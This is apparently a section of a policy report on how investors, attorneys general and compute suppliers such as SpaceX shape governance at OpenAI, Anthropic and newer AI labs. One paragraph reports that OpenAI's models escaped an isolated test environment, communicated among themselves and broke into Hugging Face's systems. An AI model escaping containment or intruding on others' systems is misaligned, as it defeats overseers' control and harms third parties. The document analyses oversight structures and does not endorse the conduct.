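SoftBank's deal with OpenAI is less of a success for conditional funding than it first appears, because SoftBank paid for a change that OpenAI already intended to make. SoftBank offered a huge sum if OpenAI ended its capped-profit structure by a specific date, OpenAI did so, and SoftBank paid. But OpenAI had announced its plan to end that structure on 27 December 2024, three months before it signed with SoftBank. Delaware's attorney general had opened a review in October 2024, after earlier news of the plan.

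Investors in OpenAI's previous round, in the autumn of 2024, had already attached this condition, calling for a restructuring within two years, as Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) reported. SoftBank mainly brought the deadline forward from the autumn of 2026 and attached far more money to it. Investors as a group probably caused the change, because OpenAI expected to need hundreds of billions of dollars for computing and few investors would supply that much in return for capped profits. It is much harder to show that SoftBank's clause in particular caused the change.

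The deadline may have had more effect on the other parties whose agreement OpenAI needed. If Microsoft vetoed the recapitalisation, OpenAI would lose the rest of SoftBank's money, so every month of delay strengthened Microsoft's bargaining position. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Realignment to Give Nonprofit Over $100 Billion Stake* (2025) called the negotiations "painful". Microsoft's bankers valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while OpenAI's bankers valued it at $353 billion. Microsoft got a 27% stake, rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032 and a promise that OpenAI would buy $250 billion of its cloud services. It gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing needs, and six days after the deal closed OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon.

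SoftBank's threat had also weakened by the autumn. SoftBank had agreed to invest at a valuation of $260 billion, not counting the new money, and by October the deal with Microsoft implied a valuation of $500 billion. If SoftBank had withheld its money, it would have lost the chance to buy shares well below the going price, and OpenAI might have sold them to someone else for more. The higher price depended on the recapitalisation, so OpenAI still had good reason to finish it. But enforcing the penalty would have hurt both sides, and they might well have extended the deadline instead.

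SoftBank's published terms covered the division of profits and did not mention the nonprofit's control of the company or any safety practice. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to remove the for-profit arm from the nonprofit's control. SoftBank's finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, told reporters that "nothing has really changed", NBC DFW reported. SoftBank apparently had no strong view on who controlled OpenAI as long as it received its shares.

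### The attorneys general's conditions

Under OpenAI's December 2024 plan, a new public benefit corporation (PBC) would have run the business, and the nonprofit would have become a separate charity working on health care, education and science. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it holds assets, could challenge the plan under charity law. If OpenAI refused their requests, it risked a lawsuit over whether it was misusing charitable property.

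OpenAI (2025) announced in May that the nonprofit would stay in control, and credited talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general. The Delaware office also says the two attorneys general prompted the change. Each side has a reason to say so, since OpenAI still needed their consent and elected officials like to show results. Musk's lawsuit and public campaigns by former employees and charities also added pressure. Still, no investor is known to have asked for the reversal, and the officials' legal power is the most plausible explanation for it.

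The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed in October 2025 not to oppose the recapitalisation, in return for about 20 commitments. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) list largely the same commitments. Under these commitments, the nonprofit alone appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

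The nonprofit also keeps a Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. Within a year, at least one other director had to serve only on the nonprofit's board.

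Several terms address the enforcement problems that OpenAI's donors ran into. OpenAI must give California 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control or to a change in the PBC's mission. Senior executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The office can hire experts to review major transactions at the nonprofit's expense, and a San Francisco court will settle disputes. Unlike Open Philanthropy's grant, the agreement has no expiry date and ends only if both parties consent in writing.

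These terms preserved much that OpenAI had planned to give up, but they did not restore the old structure. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the restructuring, compares the old and new structures in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The nonprofit used to manage the whole business and now has approval rights only over safety and security. It also lost its claim to all profits above the cap. In exchange, it received 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion, and a right to more if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The coalition worries that this right gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed when its safety committee ought to be cautious. Shareholders can remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any year.

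Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory". He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The board tried to do so in November 2023, but OpenAI's employees and Microsoft defeated it. Another attempt is unlikely because almost all of the nonprofit's directors now also sit on the PBC's board.

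### The safety committee since the agreement

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, and that its questions had delayed others. He said nobody at the company had pushed back. This is better evidence than Weissman had, but Kolter did not give the dates or the reasons. The committee's powers date from a board resolution of September 2024, before the agreement, but the attorneys general made them much harder for OpenAI to abolish.

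The committee faced a harder test in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Some staff had noticed agents communicating with one another as early as May. Not For Private Gain (2026), which checked OpenAI's compliance point by point, could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about these earlier signs. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that it has its own staff. The incident also began during internal testing, before any decision to release a model. The committee can review how OpenAI develops models, but only if it knows what is happening inside the company from week to week.

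OpenAI has met the more easily checked conditions, sometimes without much time to spare. In September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who had once advised Open Philanthropy, as the second director to serve only on the nonprofit's board. The appointment came about six weeks before the deadline, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the agreement's first year. The condition that directors ignore shareholders' interests when they discuss safety is far harder for an outsider to check. The coalition judged OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with it because of the Hugging Face incident, which is some evidence of poor safety decisions but does not show what the directors considered.

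### Could funders have replaced the attorneys general?

SoftBank and the attorneys general attached conditions to the same transaction within months of each other, so comparing them is a useful test of whether funders can substitute for a mandate. SoftBank made up to $20 billion conditional on a change in OpenAI's structure that anyone could verify. In the same contract, it could have required a safety committee with the power to stop releases, and OpenAI would have preferred that to losing half the round.

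SoftBank had no obvious reason to ask for a safety condition, because it would bear only a small part of the harm if a model injured other people. Microsoft's record is similar, since it asked for revenue, access to technology and a predictable board. Goto's reaction suggests that the investors did not fight the attorneys general's conditions, so they may have been willing to concede safety oversight to anyone who insisted on it, though only the attorneys general are known to have done so.

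The two kinds of condition may have reinforced each other. A lawsuit by either attorney general in late 2025 would probably have made OpenAI miss SoftBank's deadline. By raising the cost of delay, SoftBank unintentionally gave the attorneys general more bargaining power, just as it had helped Microsoft. A funder with no interest in safety can therefore strengthen a regulator that cares about it, if the deal needs the regulator's consent.

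Officials also have mixed motives. California's memorandum refers to the thousands of jobs OpenAI provides and the more than $1 billion a year it brings to the state's economy, and the first condition is that OpenAI keep its headquarters in California. An attorney general who fears losing a large employer may hesitate to sue it, much as the aid agencies Svensson described hesitated to withhold money they had already budgeted.

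Charity law also applied to OpenAI only because its founders had chosen to start a nonprofit. If they had set up an ordinary company in 2015, the attorneys general would have had no charitable assets to protect, and OpenAI might have had to meet only its investors' terms.

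## Investors in Anthropic and newer AI companies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was never a nonprofit, so charity law did not protect its mission. Its seven founders had all worked at OpenAI, and they incorporated Anthropic as a PBC in 2021. Investors were free to negotiate for control, but they got little at the start and have had almost none since November 2026, when Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq.

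### Large stakes without votes

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long given money to research on AI risk, led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the investment documents already provided for a committee, independent of the investors, that would start electing directors in 2023. Accepting this plan was a condition of investing. Tallinn probably didn't need much persuading, but later investors had to accept it too.

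Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the next round of $580 million in 2022. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later said he had seen enough warning signs to sell Bankman-Fried nonvoting shares and keep him off the board. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and its bankruptcy managers sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. Because the shares carried no votes, neither the bankruptcy court nor the buyers gained control of Anthropic.

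Google and Amazon had together invested about $6 billion in Anthropic by May 2024, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Neither got a board seat or ordinary voting rights. Companies of that size would normally expect a say in how the business is run, but each knew that Anthropic could turn to the other for money. Competition law may also have mattered, because British and American regulators were examining technology companies' investments in AI start-ups, and a stake without votes looks less like a takeover. Both companies also rent computing power to Anthropic, which gives them some influence even without votes.

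### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The committee in the 2021 documents became the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up in 2023. It has up to five trustees, who serve one-year terms, own no part of the company and choose their own successors. Anthropic's board picked the first five, including Paul Christiano, a researcher who now sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit.

The trust owns a special share that earns no dividends but elects directors. At first it could elect one of five directors, then two, then three. Each increase took effect on a set date or when Anthropic had raised a certain amount of money, whichever came first. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) gives the triggers for the third seat as May 2027 or $6 billion. Anthropic passed the funding target years early, so the investors' own funding brought forward the day when they could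 no longer elect most of the board.

The board later grew to seven directors, four of them elected by the trust. As of April 2026, those four included Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, so not all of the trust-elected majority are outsiders.

Before the listing, investors kept three protections:

- Some of them elected a director of their own, who in April 2026 was Yasmin Razavi of the venture-capital firm Spark Capital.
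- Certain decisions, which an unpublished agreement lists, could require the votes of either that director or 61% of the board. Four directors out of seven make only 57%, so the trust's directors would have needed at least one more vote.
- A large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" for an experimental design and said that the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. It did not publish the figure.

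AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized the failsafe because Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Fried, a Harvard law professor, thinks the failsafe makes the trust workable. He told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that trustees who know investors can remove them will push the company in the direction they prefer, but not too far. The two sides largely agree about how the trust works but disagree about whether investors should have final authority.

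### Who votes after the listing

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and raised $81.3 billion the next month in the largest initial public offering on record, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* sets out the five classes of share.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
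| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| N | Business partners, including Google and Amazon | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |

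The trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). With 50.1% of the shareholder vote, the founders decide who fills the other three seats and whether shareholder proposals pass. Each founder has one vote on how to use that 50.1%, so four people can settle these matters, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. The founders hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some options, or roughly a tenth of the company. Issuing more shares will not dilute their 50.1% of the vote.

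Other shareholders can profit if the share price rises, sell if they are unhappy, and vote, though they cannot outvote the founders. They can also sue the directors. But Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that public benefit corporation (PBC) status makes it harder to sue a board for putting safety ahead of profit. He said the status gives directors "a flexibility, not a mandate", and that, as far as he knew, members of the public could not sue a board for neglecting its mission.

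If fewer than three founders remain in their company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the F and E shares disappear and the founders' control ends, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Ordinary shareholders would then decide general matters, but the trust would still elect most of the board. Directors would also start serving staggered three-year terms, which The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) describes as a traditional defence against hostile takeovers.

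The listing also seems to have changed who can overrule the trust. In May 2026, when stockholders in general held that power, Fried and Reiter expected a public offering to dilute the founders' ability to block its use. But Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. If he is right, the threat to the trustees' authority now comes less from outside investors and more from the people they are supposed to oversee.

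### What investors might have prevented

Keeping votes from investors protects a developer from the kind of pressure that Microsoft and SoftBank put on OpenAI. Anthropic's investors cannot vote out a board that delays a model. According to the prospectus, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests".

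It also means that investors cannot correct the mistakes of the people in charge. Fried and Reiter give the example of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced, against Unilever's wishes, that it would not renew the licence of the company selling Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. The next year Unilever gave the Israeli company what it needed to sell the ice cream permanently, which the board had wanted to stop. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman, after which most of the directors left.

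They know of only three companies, including Anthropic, where people who answer to nobody can overrule investors for the sake of a mission that conflicts sharply with profit. That is too few to support a general rule. OpenAI's directors also lost to employees who threatened to leave, and giving investors a vote would not have weakened that threat. The comparison does show that directors who are independent of investors can still misjudge what will help their mission.

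Fried and Reiter think a large majority of investors would be unlikely to use their power to remove the trust's directors when humanity was in danger, partly because they would fear public criticism or government intervention. This assumes that people would recognise the danger at the time. Directors who want to hold back a profitable model will probably have uncertain evidence, and investors who stand to lose billions will have a strong incentive to doubt it.

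A company that is independent of its investors still faces pressure from competition. In February 2026 Anthropic relaxed a commitment to pause work on models it considered dangerous, saying it would not pause if a rival had released a comparable or better model. The trust already had the right to elect a majority of the board. Fried and Reiter attribute the change to competition, which would have pushed the company the same way whether or not its investors had votes.

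### Founder control at newer companies

Mira Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, after leaving OpenAI, and investors put in $2 billion. The Information reported that Murati had, in effect, a full veto over board decisions such as selling the company, dismissing executives and setting their pay. She reportedly has one more vote than all the other directors combined, so she can win any board vote alone. Lawyers told The Information that this degree of control was unprecedented but might be becoming more common. One investor had recently seen a similar arrangement at a defence AI start-up.

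Less is known about Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever and two others founded in 2024 after he left OpenAI. It had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without disclosing how it divides votes or board seats. Its founders said at the start that their business model would shield safety work from short-term commercial pressure, but they have published no legal terms that guarantee this. Humans&, founded in 2025, raised $480 million in its first round, and AMI Labs, which the AI researcher Yann LeCun co-founded, raised about $1 billion in 2026. Neither of these younger companies has disclosed its founders' voting rights.

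Gioino notes that neither Murati nor Sutskever gave an outside body power over investors, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. At Thinking Machines, Murati, the founder, has the control that Anthropic divides between its founders and a trust. This may protect the company's mission as long as she believes in it, but the rest of the board cannot outvote her if she changes her mind.

*When Everyone Wants In*, a guide to recent deals by the law firm Goodwin, describes what founders obtain in the most competitive AI funding rounds. Their shares typically carry ten votes each, and some founders control a majority of the board even after they stop working at the company. Founders may also get vetoes over mergers and later funding rounds, while investors' vetoes become narrower. For example, an investor might be able to block a sale of the company only if the sale would return less than a set multiple of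 the money invested.

Goodwin adds that such terms are confined to a small part of the market and that investor-friendly terms are still the norm elsewhere. But that small part includes the companies most likely to become frontier developers. Google's and Facebook's founders secured their control by the time their companies went public, whereas sought-after AI founders now have the most leverage at their first large round, or even earlier. A funder who hopes to set safety conditions while a company is young may find that the company has had enough other offers from the start. In the earlier inequality, O is already close to V when the founders first ask for money.

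### How venture investors usually share control

Founders with this much power at the start are unusual. Kaplan and Strömberg (2003), in *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World*, studied 213 investments by 14 venture-capital firms in 119 companies. The contracts set out separate rights to profits, board seats, votes and the proceeds if the company was sold or closed. Many made these rights depend on performance, such as reaching a profit target or winning approval for a new drug. If a company did badly, the investors took full control. If it did better, the founders kept or gained control, and if it did very well, the investors kept their claim to profits but gave up most of their other rights.

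Nearly all the contracts also converted the investors' special shares into ordinary ones if the company went public on good enough terms. An investor that wanted to protect its money had little need for the control those shares gave once the company was thriving. Someone worried about dangerous AI would need control most at that point, because a successful developer's decisions matter most. A safety condition would therefore have to remain in force after the company succeeded, and might need to become stricter as its models improved. Contracts already tie rights to milestones, so an investor could ask for a veto that took effect when a model crossed a stated capability threshold, but it would have to give up something else in the negotiation.

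Founders' bargaining power has grown since those contracts. In *Private or Public Equity?* (2022), a review of American start-ups, Ewens and Farre-Mensa report that founders raising their first round of venture capital kept about 30% more of the equity than founders had two decades earlier, and were more likely to control the board. Their earlier study, *The Deregulation of the Private Equity Markets and the Decline in IPOs* (2020), helps explain why. A 1996 federal law made it easier for private companies and the funds that back them to raise money from investors across the country. Mature start-ups could then grow on private capital, and founders used their stronger position to stay private longer.

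Other things changed over the same period, including the cost of starting a software company, so the 1996 law cannot explain the whole change. The figures are also averages for start-ups in general, few of which trained AI models. Still, they suggest that founders' control at AI companies is an extreme case of a longer trend and may well outlast the present excitement about AI.

### The 2023 responsible-AI commitments

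One answer to competition among investors is for them to agree on common conditions. In November 2023 more than 35 venture-capital firms signed voluntary commitments that Responsible Innovation Labs, an American nonprofit, had published with support from the US Department of Commerce. The commitments asked start-ups to

- get their leaders to support responsible AI and give someone the job of overseeing it
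- document how they built their systems and be open about it
- forecast the risks and benefits of their products
- audit and test those products for safety
- keep making improvements.

The investors promised much less. They said they would make reasonable efforts to encourage the companies they had invested in to adopt the commitments, and would consult the commitments when considering AI investments. They did not promise to refuse money to a company that ignored the commitments or to write them into contracts, so a start-up could reject the commitments and still get funded.

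There is little public evidence that signatories have since used the commitments. None has announced that it turned down a start-up or held back a payment because of them. Private conversations may have had some effect, but few of the venture-capital practitioners in the survey mentioned earlier thought they were good at assessing AI risks. An investor that cannot assess a risk can hardly judge whether a start-up has dealt with it.

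A firm that enforced the commitments alone would also risk losing good deals to the many firms that had not signed. Thirty-five firms acting together could have reduced that risk, much as the two funders in the earlier example regained leverage by both insisting on an audit. But this would have required them to enforce the commitments, and the group to include enough of the investors founders might otherwise turn to.

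### Influence without votes

Investors without votes can still influence a developer by giving advice, introducing customers and, above all, deciding whether to invest again. TIME reported that during OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients kept asking Israel whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. Executives who expect to need more money will take such questions seriously. But this influence fades as a company accumulates cash. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, before it sold any shares to the public.

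There is also little reason to expect investors to urge caution informally. Fried and Reiter cite the legal scholar Gad Weiss, who warns that venture capitalists may press start-ups they fund in stages to give safety a lower priority.

A public offering gives investors another chance to influence the company, because it has to offer terms that pension funds and other institutions will accept if it wants to sell them shares. *Misalignment Under the Radar*, a paper on unequal voting rights, cites evidence that institutions invest less in companies with such rights and invest more when companies abolish them. In 2019 the investment firm Carlyle announced that it would give up its two classes of shares after a leading index provider decided to exclude new companies with unequal voting rights from some of its main indices. The provider later reversed that decision.

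Anthropic's offering is evidence that this pressure can be weak. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that PBC status might lead some investors to discount the stock. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares, up from the planned 825 million, at $83 each, above its initial range of $70 to $78. The price rose further on the first day of trading. Investors might have paid more for shares with real voting power, but any discount they applied was too small to make the founders give up control.

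The offering gave the public more information because securities law required Anthropic to describe its share classes and main risks, including details critics had wanted for years about the trust. Investors did not have to bargain for these disclosures, since the law requires them of any company selling shares to the public.

OpenAI may face more pressure when it goes public. Fried told Gioino that if investors object to its structure, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to change their October 2025 agreement with the company. In that case, investors would have used their influence to weaken the nonprofit's control over safety.

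## Access to computing power: the Colossus lease and public supercomputers

Frontier developers spend much of the money they raise on compute. Compute was Anthropic's largest operating expense in the second quarter of 2026, at $5.6 billion against revenue of $11.6 billion. Anthropic told prospective investors that demand for advanced AI would probably exceed supply, with the availability of compute as the main limit, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*.

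In theory, this makes a compute supplier more powerful than an investor. An investor cannot easily recover money that a developer has already spent, but a data centre's owner supplies computing power hour by hour and can stop. Few other companies own enough chips to replace that supplier, and building a data centre is slow. Teslarati's *SpaceX's Anthropic deal has a catch, and Elon Musk just addressed it* reports Musk's claim that his company can open one in eight or nine months, while competitors need two and a half years. In November 2023, Microsoft's data centres helped make its offer to OpenAI's staff credible.

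### Four roles for compute providers

*Governing Through the Cloud*, which Lennart Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, proposes that compute providers take on four roles:

- As securers, they would protect customers' models from theft and their services from attack.
- As record keepers, they would log which customers use how much compute, which would help investigators after an incident.
- As verifiers, they would check who their customers are and whether the customers' reports about their systems are true.
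- As enforcers, they would restrict or cut off compute for customers that break the rules.

Governments already use other private companies in this way. Airlines check passengers' identities and deny boarding to some of them, and banks keep records that help expose money laundering.

Without reading a customer's data, a provider can probably tell from billing records and basic measurements of chip use whether the customer is training a large model or running an existing one for users, and how much compute the job has used. These records and measurements don't show what data the model is being trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. To find that out, the provider would need either access to the customer's code and data or techniques, still under development, that let a customer prove such facts without revealing everything else.

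Heim and colleagues meant these roles to complement the regulation of developers, with a government deciding what developers must do and providers helping to check and enforce it. Their main example was a 2023 US executive order that required cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Without such a rule, a provider that wants to police its customers has to set its own standard, as Musk appeared to do in May 2026.

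### SpaceX's lease to Anthropic

Musk's AI company, xAI, built the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024 to train Grok, a competitor to Anthropic's Claude. SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, acquired xAI in February 2026 and by May had moved Grok's training to a newer site, Colossus 2. That left SpaceX with more chips than Grok could use. An analyst quoted in Roytburg's *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (2026) estimated that Grok was earning less than $1 billion a year, while Anthropic was on course for more than $40 billion and did not have enough chips to serve its users.

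On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would take all of Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts of capacity. It must have wanted the chips badly to accept a site whose gas turbines had at first run without permits under the Clean Air Act. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, called signing up with this data centre in particular "a really bad look". SpaceX later disclosed that the deal extended to Colossus 2 and covered about 325,000 chips.

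Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a discount in May and June while SpaceX brought the chips into service. Reporters therefore described a three-year contract worth nearly $45 billion. Musk objected that it was really a 180-day lease. He wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term because it might need the compute back, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. Neither company could give notice in the first three months, and after that either could leave on 90 days' notice.

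The companies amended their agreements several times between May and October, and the sums grew quickly.

| Where the terms appeared | Monthly price at full capacity | Most Anthropic could pay | When either side can give 90 days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's prospectus, June 2026 | $1.25 billion | about $45 billion | after three months |
| Anthropic's draft prospectus, September 2026 | not reported | $84.5 billion | start date not reported |
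| Anthropic's prospectus, October 2026 | about $3.1 billion | $120.5 billion | after January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |

Anthropic kept the October terms in its amended filing of 10 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). Anthropic will pay SpaceX the maximum of $120.5 billion for computing power only if neither company withdraws before 2029. Anthropic expects SpaceX to deliver the last of the capacity in December 2026. Under the ordinary notice terms, either company could end an agreement in April 2027 at the earliest.

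### The condition Musk announced

When the deal became public, Musk wrote on X that he had spent much of the previous week with senior people at Anthropic and was impressed by their efforts to make Claude good for humanity. He said SpaceX would rent compute to AI companies that took "the right steps", just as it launches satellites for its competitors, but reserved the right to take the compute back if their AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". The satellite comparison understates SpaceX's power over companies that rent its compute, because SpaceX cannot retrieve a competitor's satellite after launch.

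This was a private version of the enforcer role, and nobody outside the two companies can tell whether it is in the contract. Roytburg noted that the press release did not mention it. SpaceX did not file the contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock-market regulator, and in late May SEC staff asked whether it had considered doing so. A company generally has to file an ordinary business contract only in certain cases, such as when its business depends substantially on that contract. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter article that quotes the correspondence, reports that SpaceX's lawyers said its business did not depend on Anthropic, since the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" and either party could leave on 90 days' notice.

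Both companies describe the main terms in their prospectuses. The passages that Cape Fear Advisors quotes cover capacity, price and notice, and none refers to harm to humanity.

SpaceX may not need such a clause. Once the initial periods end, it can end the agreements for any reason, including a belief that Claude is dangerous. Musk seems to agree. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Names 2 Anthropic Favorites Ahead Of Its IPO* reports that on 18 November he described the agreements as short-term deals that either party could terminate, and said he would end them if he felt Anthropic was doing something "really terrible for the world".

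A separate clause would matter mainly if it let SpaceX act at once, because the ordinary ninety-day period, though reasonable for winding up a lease, is far too long for an emergency. If SpaceX concluded in December 2026 that one of Anthropic's models was dangerous, the ordinary terms would require it to keep supplying compute until at least April, and Anthropic would presumably spend those months moving the model to another supplier.

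### What SpaceX would lose by enforcing it

SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $14.6 billion. One customer supplied 34.5% of that, or about $5 billion, and Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). All other customers, including the US government, paid about $9.5 billion. At the full price of $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic will pay $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as all the other customers paid in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX would lose that amount if it went three months without Anthropic's rent.

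SpaceX would lose the full $9.3 billion only if the chips stood idle. It could look for another tenant during the 90 days' notice, while Anthropic was still paying, and would lose almost nothing if the new tenant moved in immediately at the same price. Other companies do want SpaceX's computing power. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) reported, and smaller developers also rent from SpaceX.

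But Google's rent is less than a third of Anthropic's, and very few companies could use so much capacity at once. SpaceX could use the chips for Grok, though it would probably earn much less from them. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX now makes more than half its money by renting compute to the two companies, and that Musk has sidelined some of SpaceX's own AI projects.

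SpaceX's threat is therefore credible while chips are scarce, but carrying it out would become expensive in a glut. SpaceX has also become more dependent on Anthropic since it told the SEC that it had no significant dependence on the company. The monthly price Anthropic pays has more than doubled, and the two companies have pushed back the first date on which either can give notice.

The exit clause may be more useful for raising the rent than for enforcing safety conditions. In November the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya suggested that, if data centres became scarcer, SpaceX could give notice and then offer the same capacity at two or three times the price. He argued that Anthropic would have little choice but to pay. Musk replied that the clause works both ways, because SpaceX's revenue would fall if compute became plentiful and cheap. Neither was talking about safety, but a supplier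 that uses its leverage to raise the rent has less left to get a safety condition, because each extra dollar makes the developer less willing to accept other terms.

### Deciding what harms humanity

Musk did not define harm or name anyone to judge it, so it is unclear whether a model harms humanity if criminals use it to break into a hospital's computers, or if it puts a million people out of work. His record makes his judgment hard to predict. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* recounts that in February 2026 he called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil", claiming that it hated white people, Asians, heterosexuals and men. If the lease had existed then, he could have cited the condition. Three months later he met Anthropic's staff, said that nobody had set off his "evil detector", and leased the company a supercomputer.

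Willison assumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm and called this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic. Gene Munster, an investor who gave the deal an 80% chance of lasting two years, told Roytburg that the provision mattered less than who was running it. A condition like this gives Anthropic a reason to stay on good terms with Musk, but not necessarily to make its models safer. It could even do harm, because Anthropic publishes tests in which its models behave badly and might publish fewer if the owner of Colossus could end the lease over the results. There is no sign that this has happened.

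SpaceX is a rival as well as the supplier, and its commercial interests do not have much to do with how dangerous Claude is. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) promotes Grok as one of the world's most advanced models and explains that Musk will control the election of the company's directors. Musk has said that SpaceX might want the chips back if compute became "super tight". If SpaceX ended the lease just as it needed more chips for Grok, outsiders could not tell whether a stated concern about safety was sincere. At other times, $3.1 billion a month gives SpaceX a strong incentive to overlook real harm.

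A better condition would rely on what a data centre's owner can observe. SpaceX could require an independent test of any model trained with more than a stated amount of its compute, and could refuse to run the model for customers until the tester had reported. SpaceX could probably tell from its own measurements when training had passed the limit, and a tester with no stake in Grok would judge the result. Anthropic could still avoid the limit by training elsewhere, since it divides its work among several suppliers and each sees only part of it. To prevent this, the suppliers would have to agree on a common condition or share their records, and competitors that share customers' records risk breaching competition law.

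### Anthropic's other suppliers

The September draft of Anthropic's prospectus listed the company's minimum spending commitments to three large cloud companies. Dividing each commitment by the length of its contract gives a rough monthly average to compare with SpaceX's price.

| Supplier | Commitment | Period | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $111.1 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $1.3 billion |
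| Amazon | $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $0.9 billion |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | $0.4 billion |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 to 2029 | $3.1 billion at full capacity |

Anthropic will soon pay SpaceX more each month than its average monthly commitments to the other three suppliers combined. The comparison is crude, because the other figures are minimums and Anthropic may not spread its payments evenly. It also leaves out $161.2 billion of equipment leases connected with the chipmaker Broadcom. By November, Anthropic's commitments to all suppliers had grown to about $900.9 billion. Even so, Anthropic could not easily replace SpaceX within 90 days. In the earlier inequality, O is well below V for now, and SpaceX could probably get Anthropic to accept a fairly burdensome safety condition if it wanted one.

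The cloud companies negotiated very different terms. Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon for the agreed capacity whether or not it uses it. It can cancel Microsoft's contract only if Microsoft commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it, and neither side can cancel the Broadcom leases unless the other defaults. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) presents these contracts as a victory for the suppliers, who get paid even if Anthropic's business disappoints.

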